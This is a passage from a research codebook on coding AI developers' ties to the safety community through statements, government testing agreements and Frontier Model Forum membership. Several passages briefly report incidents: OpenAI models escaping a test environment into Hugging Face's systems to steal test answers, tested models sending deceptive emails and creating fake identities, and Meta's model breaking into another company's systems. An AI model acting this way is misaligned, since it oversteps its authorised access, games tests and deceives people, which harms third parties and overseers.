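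Meta went from no signatories in October 2025 to 62 nine months later, partly because the 2026 request was milder. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters deliberately left out the full extent of the danger so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that they were playing down the danger. Someone could therefore have signed in 2026 while doubting that AI can cause extinction at all.

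Shortly before the later statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the AI companies afterwards. Even an engineer who had never met anyone from the safety community had a good reason to sign that week. In May 2023 there had been no such incident, and the text reached the companies through people who already worried about extinction. The 2023 signatures are therefore better evidence of a tie to the safety community. Later signatures belong in separate columns, each with its date and what the signatories asked for.

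## Testing agreements with government safety institutes

A testing agreement gives a government safety institute access to a developer's models, often before their public release. This is a bigger commitment than signing a statement about extinction, which gives nobody access. That makes agreements attractive as a measure of ties to the safety community, but the institutes have changed since the first developers signed, especially the American one. An agreement from 2026 may reflect a developer's relations with the White House more than those with the safety community.

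### What each side gets

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, outlines the terms. Government staff can evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question about pathogens. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

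A British test from July 2026 shows how much access a developer can give a government institute. The UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The public could not normally have switched the classifiers off, so a test like this is good evidence that the developer cooperated.

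In return, the developer learns about weaknesses it may have missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with identifying specific vulnerabilities and challenging the company's assumptions about what evidence its threat models need. Anthropic has good reason to praise government partners, so its account is stronger evidence that it receives feedback than that the feedback is useful.

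Access also carries a risk for the developer. Fritz Jean-Louis, a cybersecurity adviser, welcomed the US agreements but asked how they would protect intellectual property, according to a report that longform.social reposted.

### Why the early agreements looked like ties

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and soon turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first such body. The United States announced one that November, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. A developer could legally refuse to work with them, so its consent was some evidence of what it wanted.

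The early institutes also recruited from the safety community. Paul Christiano headed safety at the US institute. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then at OpenAI. Araujo and colleagues write that the British staff included "some of the best AI safety experts in the world", but give no names or numbers. A researcher could get firmer evidence by applying the staff count to the institutes.

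The evidence about methods is stronger. Both institutes made dangerous-capability testing, which METR had helped to establish, central to their work. The British taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, listed ARC Evals (METR's former name) and the Center for AI Safety among its partners. In the declaration they signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments also named loss of control and "alignment with human intent" among their concerns, which are the safety community's own subjects.

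A testing agreement ties a developer to the community indirectly, through the institute's staff. Nobody at the developer needs to know anyone from METR, as long as the institute's testers do. The strength of the tie therefore depends on who works at the institute during the test, and it can weaken even if nothing changes at the developer.

In 2024 the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, while the British one had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. So giving the British institute access that year may well have led to more testing than signing an agreement with the American one.

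A coder should not count membership of the US institute's consortium, which was a much looser arrangement. A company could join without handing over a model, or without having one at all. The February 2024 member list from NIST (2024) includes Meta, Microsoft and METR, but also Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and the health company Kaiser Permanente.

### The American record

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. These were its only publicly known agreements until 5 May 2026, when it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the first two. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of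 understanding. The date of the new terms is not public, so the codebook should say "by 5 May 2026".

That left Meta and Amazon. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was emailing Meta to press for access to its most capable models. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Times as describing Meta as the only major US developer that had not agreed to reviews. Meta replied that it was still working through the details, as quoted in TechRadar's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

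There is no public announcement that Meta signed the agreement it had been negotiating. Meta attended a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, where the companies present accepted a new system of government reviews. A coder might reasonably guess that this acceptance replaced the agreement, but without evidence of a signature, the entry should read "none found", with the August acceptance in a separate column.

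Amazon also had no agreement on record, but the New York Times did not call it a holdout. The most likely reason is that nobody in Washington considered its models among the most advanced. In *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) reported that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work, conceded that its models "haven't been at the frontier" but hoped to close the gap within a year.

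In September 2026, Amazon called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards before any model's release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Its spokesman also expected the industry to work with governments on suitable protections, as 凤凰网's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) reported. These statements score nothing on this measure because they give no institute access to a model. Still, a coder who marks Amazon as weakly tied should note that its lack of a testing agreement may reflect the quality of its models rather than its distance from the safety community.

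### The British record and the coding for 2024

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, governments and companies held a session on testing models before release. All seven developers took part, Amazon through its cloud division and Google DeepMind alongside its parent company. The British government presented the outcome as a shared plan for testing, but the companies signed no contract.

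Anthropic signed a formal memorandum with the British government later, in February 2025, followed by OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These memoranda also cover matters such as public services and economic growth, so a coder has to check which clauses concern the institute.

Published tests show a different pattern. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) describes the report's findings on the model's biological capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, and reports serious shortcomings in both areas. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 model followed in December. The British institute had also published results for five models in May 2024, but it identified them only by colours, so readers cannot tell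 which developers' models it tested.

| Rule, applied at the end of 2024 | Developers that score 1 |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the US institute | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Promise of early access to the British government | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Either of these | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Named in a joint report on a test before release | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Took part in the Bletchley session on testing | All seven |

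At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind rates as weakly tied if the coder counts only the US institute, and strongly tied if either institute is enough. The either-institute rule seems fairer, because the company is based in London and had promised the British government access more than a year before its American rivals signed with the US institute. The Bletchley session is too loose a criterion, because every developer would score 1 and the measure could not separate strong ties from weak ones.

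Dates also affect the result. If the coder applies the one-year margin to a model released in December 2024, the American agreements do not count for any developer because they were only four months old, but the British promises of June 2023 count for three. A coder who ignored the British promises would conclude that none of the seven developers had a tie of this kind.

### From safety institute to national security review

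The US body, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has had three names in three years. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The body kept testing models after the 2025 change, which Axios had expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

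The centre's instructions changed more than its daily work. NIST says the renegotiated agreements reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The centre is now industry's main government contact for testing, and it also compares American AI with foreign competitors'. It can still look for catastrophic risks, but the purpose that attracted people from the safety community is no longer its main one.

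One appointment suggests that the administration became wary of such people. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in 2026 and reportedly lost the job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. Reports do not establish that Burns lost the job because of his background, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier that year would be enough to explain it.

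On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, and the government may keep the criteria secret. That month the national cyber director also told the centre to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026).

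The administration finished the details of the review system on or shortly before 3 August, when an official confirmed it to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials discussed the framework with the companies the next day and decided not to publish it. CBS News reported that it was still secret on 10 September. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan gathered that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", although one person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either term. Companies submit models that are close to launch, and the government holds them in secure environments where even the developer's staff may have limited access.

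A mix of officials runs the framework's reviews, and no single agency is in charge, so a company that accepts the framework has not necessarily agreed to anything with a safety institute. The framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that releases only such models might have nothing to submit, in which case the coder should write "not applicable" rather than zero.

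AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies that took part. It doesn't list Amazon or xAI, but the list is incomplete, so both are "unknown".

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Eight weeks later, technology executives had lunch with Trump and agreed on a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of safety controls at AI companies but has no penalties or timetable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*.

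The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. He never signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and three months before the accord, Meta had been the administration's last major holdout on testing. His part in the accord is hard to attribute to a long association with the safety community.

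A task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has since agreed dates for the accord with the companies that signed it, though the commitments remain voluntary. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee's first review by then.

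A company's choice of auditor may be better evidence of its ties to the safety community than its signing of the accord. A signatory that hired METR would gain a direct, dated tie to an alignment organisation, which the coder could record, while hiring a large accounting firm would create no such tie. A coder should therefore leave the accord out of the measure and revisit it once the companies name their auditors.

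| Developer | Agreement with the US institute | August 2026 framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024; new terms by May 2026 | Accepted | Signed |
| OpenAI | August 2024; new terms by May 2026 | Accepted | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Accepted, through Google | Signed, through Google |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Accepted | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | None found | Accepted | Signed |
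| Amazon | None found | Unknown | Attended, did not sign |
| xAI | May 2026 | Unknown | Signed, through SpaceX |

Microsoft and Meta get opposite classifications from the agreements and the accord. If the coder treats the two "none found" entries as zero, each column has five strongly tied developers and two weakly tied ones, and the columns match for five of the seven. Chance alone would produce about four matches, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.3. The agreements and the accord are not interchangeable, even though both concern AI safety and involve the US government.

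### Whether a signature in 2026 is still a tie to the safety community

There is a reasonable case for counting a testing agreement with a government centre as a tie to the AI safety community, whatever the centre is called. The tests still rely largely on methods that the safety community developed. A developer that supplies a model without safeguards, so that specialists can find out whether it helps with a serious attack, is doing much of what METR would ask of it. Its employees also have to answer the specialists' questions and respond to their findings. If some of the specialists came from alignment organisations, the agreement puts the developer in contact with that community.

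Contact with government testers may matter most for developers with few recorded staff or financial ties to the safety community, such as Microsoft and xAI. Regular meetings could be one of the few ways the community's ideas reach their engineers.

The first opposing argument is that developers are under pressure to agree. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the new system a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, a developer accepts reviews for the same reason that a restaurant accepts inspections, and its consent is no evidence of its beliefs or its ties to the safety community. The emails to Meta support his view. So does Meta's quick change of position, since nothing suggests that its ties to that community grew over that summer.

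Control over the testing has also moved towards the White House and the security agencies. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI, complained that the administration had "buried" the work in the national security apparatus. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An xAI engineer who submits a model for testing may now deal mostly with people from the security agencies.

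The case against counting agreements as ties is stronger for the American ones signed in 2026. Even if the safety community persuaded the government to test models, counting these agreements would confuse the community's influence on the government with its access to particular companies. American agreements from 2024 are better evidence of a tie, because the institute had little power then and a senior member of the community ran its safety work.

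The British agreements are an intermediate case. The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, so a coder should not assume that it has stayed the same either. A list of each institute's testers and their previous employers would settle much of the argument. For example, if a third of the American centre's testers in 2026 had come from alignment organisations, that year's agreements should count after all.

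### Signed, renewed or tested

The codebook should have separate columns for the signing of an agreement, its renewal and the testing itself, because a developer can have one without the others.

| Column | What scores 1 | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | The institute or the developer has announced an agreement that gives the institute access to models | A hope of signing; membership of the 2024 consortium; the September 2026 accord |
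| Renewed | Either party has confirmed that the agreement continues, or has new terms | Silence after a change of government |
| Tested | A report names a model that the developer gave the institute special access to | A test of a model that anyone could use or download |
| Government review | The developer has accepted reviews by the wider government | Attendance at a meeting |

The "Signed" column is the best basis for a main score, because an announcement has a date and both parties have a reason to publicise it. The column can overstate a tie, since a company might sign and then send the institute nothing for a year. It can also miss a tie, as it would have when British testers worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic had any published memorandum with their government.

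A coder needs to record the renewal date as well as the original date, because new terms can change what the tie means. Anthropic's American agreement, for example, might count as a tie to the safety community from August 2024 until the renegotiation, and as a tie to the government after that. Recording only the original date would apply the 2024 meaning to the agreement in 2026, while recording only the renewal date would leave out almost two years of cooperation.

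The number of developers with an American agreement rose from two to five on 5 May 2026, but because of the one-year margin, the classification will not change until May 2027. For a model released in December 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI have an American agreement old enough to count.

A record of actual tests would be the most direct evidence of cooperation, but it has become harder to compile. NIST gave only a total for the centre's evaluations, with no breakdown by developer, and most new evaluations will not be public because of the instruction to stop publishing. A missing report was weak evidence before June 2026 that no test had happened, but for later models it is hardly evidence at all. The entry for those models should be "unknown".

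Counting tests is also the most contaminated form of the measure, so it can make ties look more closely related to testing than they are. The codebook should mark contamination as "yes" for tests and "partly" for signatures, because a signature doesn't show whether the developer runs its own tests.

A developer can have its models tested for dangerous capabilities without an announced agreement with a government institute, so a study that uses agreements as a proxy for testing can miss such tests. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Irregular, a private firm, had set up the evaluation wrongly and left the model with internet access. The accident is evidence that Meta had its models tested for a dangerous capability at a time when it had no announced agreement with the US institute.

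### Models that institutes test without an agreement

An institute does not need permission to test a model that is public. The US centre has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. The centre's testers could run them on government computers and alter their safeguards without asking the company.

DeepSeek should score zero on this measure and is a good counterexample for the codebook. The company didn't offer early access or a special version, and there is no sign that it asked for feedback. The centre had its own reason to examine DeepSeek, since the Trump administration wants to know how close Chinese models are to American ones. A tie has to involve some action by the developer, because otherwise the most closely watched foreign companies would appear to be among the best connected to the safety community.

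The same rule applies to the seven developers. If the US centre downloads one of Meta's Llama models and tests it, this creates no tie with Meta, just as a safety agency creates no tie with a car maker by buying one of its cars from a dealer. The coder can record such tests in a separate column. The tests may still affect the developer's behaviour, because a company that expects outsiders to publish a bad result has a reason to run the test itself first.

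Some cases fall between a public download and a formal agreement. A developer might answer the testers' questions after release, or give them free use of a model that other customers pay for. This is much less cooperation than handing over an unreleased model, and it should count only in a looser version of the measure that the researcher reports separately. If the public record does not show how the testers got access, the entry is "unknown". For closed models, a report that the testers switched off the developer's safeguards is usually enough to show cooperation, because the testers would have needed the developer's help.

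## Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

AI developers also cooperate with each other on safety, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Membership is easy to record but hard to interpret, because the Forum's members are developers and a company must already have safety practices to join.

### Members, money and the sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In a joint statement (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), they promised to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI such as detecting cancer. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, and the Forum's news list shows no new members since then. On 4 June 2026, the Forum's executive director named the same six companies to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

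In November 2026 the Forum released a system for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from five members but nobody from Meta. This isn't enough evidence to code Meta as having left the Forum, but it is a reason to check the membership page again and save a copy.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its budget is small for a body with such rich members. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year, 61% of spending went on programmes and 35% on administration.

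All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It covers model weaknesses, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Competitors who exchange information can break antitrust law, so the Forum first worked with the companies' lawyers on legal protections.

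Sharing is voluntary, so signing does not oblige a company to reveal anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged jailbreak collections, safety protocols and details of security flaws. These exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which members contribute and which only receive.

### What the three criteria select for

The first admission criterion is the ability to build or deploy frontier models at scale. In 2023 the founders defined these as models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The Forum now requires a general-purpose model to outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

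In effect, a company must be less than a year behind the leader. For example, if the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 60 on a set of benchmarks and the newest model scores 85, a company whose model scores 65 qualifies. The criterion therefore selects for money, computing power and skilled engineers, and meeting it does not indicate how much contact a company has with the safety community.

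The second criterion is a record of safety practice, and the Frontier Model Forum divides it into three requirements:

- The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It must show that it assesses models throughout their life, and that an assessment can delay or suspend deployment.
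- It must show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.

The acknowledgement is much milder than the 2023 statement on extinction, which Meta's leaders did not sign. The other requirements cause the contamination. A company that never tested for dangerous capabilities would struggle to meet them, so members probably test because the Forum admits only companies that do. The admission rule therefore pushes *s*, the share of strongly tied developers that test, towards 1. This makes a negative gap *s* − *w* very unlikely, whether or not the safety community influenced anyone.

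The contamination is partial, so the codebook entry should be "partly". A company might meet the requirements with general safety reviews that include little work on weapons or autonomy, and the evidence applicants submit is not public. The founders also wrote the original criteria, so no existing member judged their applications.

Requiring a year between joining and the model's release does not solve this problem, because the safety practices had to exist before the company joined. Counting only new kinds of testing introduced after admission would help in principle. But Amazon and Meta signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day after they joined (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). If either company later expanded its testing, the dates could not show whether the Forum or the commitments prompted it.

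The third criterion is willingness to contribute. Members must take part in workshops and other activities, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The membership page lists no fee, but if the six companies had contributed equally to the $3 million of revenue, each would have paid $500,000 that year, or $1.5 million over three years at the same rate. Either amount would be negligible for any of them. The larger commitment may be the time specialists spend in working groups, for which nobody publishes a figure.

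If the minimum term applied to Amazon and Meta when they joined, they are committed to the Forum until May 2027. Staying after that date would be a new choice, so it would be better evidence of their attitude to the Forum than staying until then.

### The case for counting membership as a tie

The staff measure does not count links between developers. By the same reasoning, membership of the Frontier Model Forum, which consists of developers, is at best an indirect tie to the AI safety community.

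The strongest evidence of a more direct connection is the AI Safety Fund, a research grant programme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (October 2023) lists the donors as the four founding companies, Eric Schmidt, two charitable foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of the safety community. They committed more than $10 million, mainly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

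The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. Some of the money paid for the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test uses 322 questions, many based on original photographs and micrographs, to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers can use it to check models for dangerous capabilities, so the fund has contributed to dangerous-capability testing, the practice that the comparison is meant to explain.

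The second group of recipients, named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, includes Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, and FAR.AI, another safety research organisation. But four of the 11 recipients are universities, and others work on cybersecurity or biology. The fund therefore supports the safety community in the narrow sense, but also a good deal of other research.

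These grants are ties that run from the developers to the recipients, and that direction matters more now that the Forum runs the fund itself. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund until June 2025, when it announced that the institute would close. Companies whose models Apollo might test now oversee the Forum, which manages Apollo's grant.

Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's named donors. A coder who treats membership as a tie because of the fund should therefore apply that reasoning only to the four founders.

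The Forum's working groups are a second possible connection. Specialists from the member companies meet outside experts on biosafety, and their discussions helped produce a May 2025 brief on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Methods that began at METR could plausibly reach Amazon through an Anthropic engineer at a workshop, but tracing this would require attendance lists.

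### The case against

The Forum's board has few obvious links to the safety community. The annual report lists six members. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have titles in policy or global affairs, Amazon's is a director in its cloud business, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a general policy institute in Washington. A policy executive may have worked at an alignment organisation, but the staff measure would already record that.

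Companies mainly had policy and legal executives speak about joining. When the Frontier Model Forum announced that Meta and Amazon had joined, it quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, Amazon's head of public policy and general counsel. Of the founding companies, only Anthropic quoted its chief executive in 2023.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to join a trade body. They can shape standards that regulators may later adopt, and membership makes them look responsible while requiring little of them. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the Forum "mostly symbolic" at its launch because no government could punish a member for breaking its rules. The later sharing agreement weakens that criticism because exchanging jailbreaks has a practical use, but the agreement is still voluntary.

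Safety and commercial interest are hard to separate in the Forum's work on "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a serious security concern. Preventing this would also protect Forum members' products from cheaper competitors. He recommended clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, but declined to advocate particular measures because the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

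Given these motives, a company with no interest in the safety community would have good reasons to join the Forum, so membership alone is weak evidence of a tie. The motives don't make the Forum's safety work worthless.

### Coding membership

The coder records each developer as a founder, a later member, a former member or never a member, along with the dates it joined and left. No member is known to have left. Google's membership counts for Google DeepMind, and a Google DeepMind executive represents Google on the Forum's board.

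| Developer | Status | Joined | Counts for models released from | Named donor to the AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | 26 July 2023 | 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Founder | 26 July 2023 | 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Founder, through Google | 26 July 2023 | 26 July 2024 | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | Founder | 26 July 2023 | 26 July 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Later member | 20 May 2024 | 20 May 2025 | No |
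| Amazon | Later member | 20 May 2024 | 20 May 2025 | No |
| xAI | Never a member | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

The simplest rule gives 1 to any current member. For a model released in December 2026, six developers score 1 and only xAI scores 0, so *w* depends entirely on what one company does. A stricter rule gives 1 only to founders, so four developers score 1 and three score 0. This is partly justified because the founders set up the Forum and paid into the fund, but it also favors companies that were already prominent in July 2023, the month xAI launched.

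The sharing agreement doesn't need its own column yet, because every member has signed it and the column would repeat the membership score. That could change, because in February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. A non-member that takes part should keep its 0 for membership and get a dated entry in a new column for information sharing.

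### Why a company might be absent

The member list is complete, so a company that is not on it scores zero. The coder should record the reason for a company's absence separately, because the Forum may have refused the company, or the company may be ineligible, uninvited or uninterested. A company probably doesn't need an invitation to join, since the founders welcomed any organisation that met their criteria and the Forum gives an address for enquiries about joining. Neither the Forum nor the absent companies discussed here appear to have given a reason, so the entry for each is "unknown", though some explanations are more likely than others.

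xAI was new when the Forum began, but that stopped being an explanation once it had competitive models. Nor has it ignored the Forum's work. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the Forum's best practices, including its red-teaming protocols, among the standards the company refers to. By publishing that framework xAI also met at least part of the second criterion. Whether it could satisfy the rest is unclear, and so is whether it ever applied.

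Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and its interests differ from those of the Forum's members. In July 2026 it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with partners including IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems open AI tools they can control themselves. Nvidia's absence from the Forum is therefore more likely due to lack of interest than to refusal. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, a post on a shop's blog, reports that xAI also joined, but a coder should confirm this with the alliance before recording it.

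A developer that belongs to another alliance can still join the Forum. Meta and IBM started an alliance that included none of the Forum's founders, according to ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*. Meta later joined the Forum.

For Mistral, a French developer, a coder would first check eligibility by comparing its best model with those that have been in wide use for a year. If Mistral does not meet that standard, its absence from the Forum reflects the strength of its models and is not evidence of its attitude to safety.

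The written criteria do not exclude Chinese developers, and one that was less than a year behind the leader would pass the capability test. The practical obstacles are large, however. Members share information about national security threats, and export control law may limit what they can share with a Chinese company. Meserole's testimony also mentions accusations that DeepSeek copied American models. A zero for DeepSeek may therefore reflect relations between the United States and China more than the company's distance from the safety community.

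## Which developers count as weakly tied under each measure

The table below shows how much the five measures differ in their scores for the seven developers. It covers 31 December 2024 and, for each measure, the latest date with usable evidence.

### Scores on two dates

A developer scores 1 in the staff column if public records show at least one person from a listed alignment organisation working there on that date, and 1 in the funding column if an EA-linked funder has ever paid it. Signatures on the 2023 statement have two columns because the chief-executive rule and the looser rule for executives and co-founders produce different groups. Under the looser rule, a signature counts for the signatory's current employer. Only agreements with the US institute count as testing agreements, and any current member of the Frontier Model Forum scores 1. The scores ignore the one-year margin between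 a tie and a model's release because it works differently for each model.

Each cell shows the score for the end of 2024 before the slash and the latest score after it. A question mark means "unknown". An asterisk means a search found nothing. Under the codebook, this result counts as unknown, but the table provisionally counts it as 0 because the groups would otherwise be incomplete.

| Developer | Staff on record | EA-linked money | Chief executive signed | Executive or co-founder signed | US testing agreement | Forum member |
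|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI | ? / ? | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 / ? | 1 / 1 if Tallinn counts | 1 / ? | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Microsoft | ? / 1 | ? / ? | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Meta | ? / ? | ? / ? | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0* | 1 / 1 |
| Amazon | ? / ? | ? / ? | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0* | 0 / 0* | 1 / 1 |
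| xAI | ? / ? | ? / ? | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0* | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Latest date | Varies | November 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The zeros in each column make up the weakly tied group for that measure.

| Measure | Weakly tied at the end of 2024 | Weakly tied at the latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | No group | No group |
| EA-linked money | No group | No group |
| Chief executive's signature | Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI | The same four, and possibly Google DeepMind |
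| Executive's or co-founder's signature | Meta, Amazon | Amazon, xAI |
| US testing agreement | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI | Meta, Amazon |
| Forum membership | xAI | xAI |

At the end of 2024, one to five companies counted as weakly tied, depending on the measure. No developer counted as weakly tied under all four measures for which there is enough evidence. A researcher who reported only that "weakly tied developers" behaved in some way could have meant xAI alone or most of the industry.

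The staff and funding measures don't identify any developer as weakly tied, because no public record is complete enough to show that any of the seven developers lacks such a tie. These two measures most closely track how the safety community could influence a developer, so the measures that can sort all seven are mostly the less informative ones.

### Cohen's kappa for one pair of measures

Two measures that both rate most developers as strongly tied will often agree by chance, so counting the developers on which they agree can mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Executives' signatures and Forum membership at the end of 2024 illustrate the problem.

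| | Forum member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Executive or co-founder signed | 4 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft) | 1 (xAI) |
| None signed | 2 (Meta, Amazon) | 0 |

The two measures agree only on the four developers that have both ties, because every developer has at least one. Observed agreement is therefore 4/7, or 0.571.

Five of the seven developers have an executive's signature and six are Forum members. If the two measures were unrelated, a developer would have both ties with probability 5/7 × 6/7 = 30/49 and neither with probability 2/7 × 1/7 = 2/49. The measures would therefore agree with probability 32/49, or 0.653, which is about 4.6 of the seven developers.

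Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount beyond chance that is possible in principle:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.571 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = −0.24

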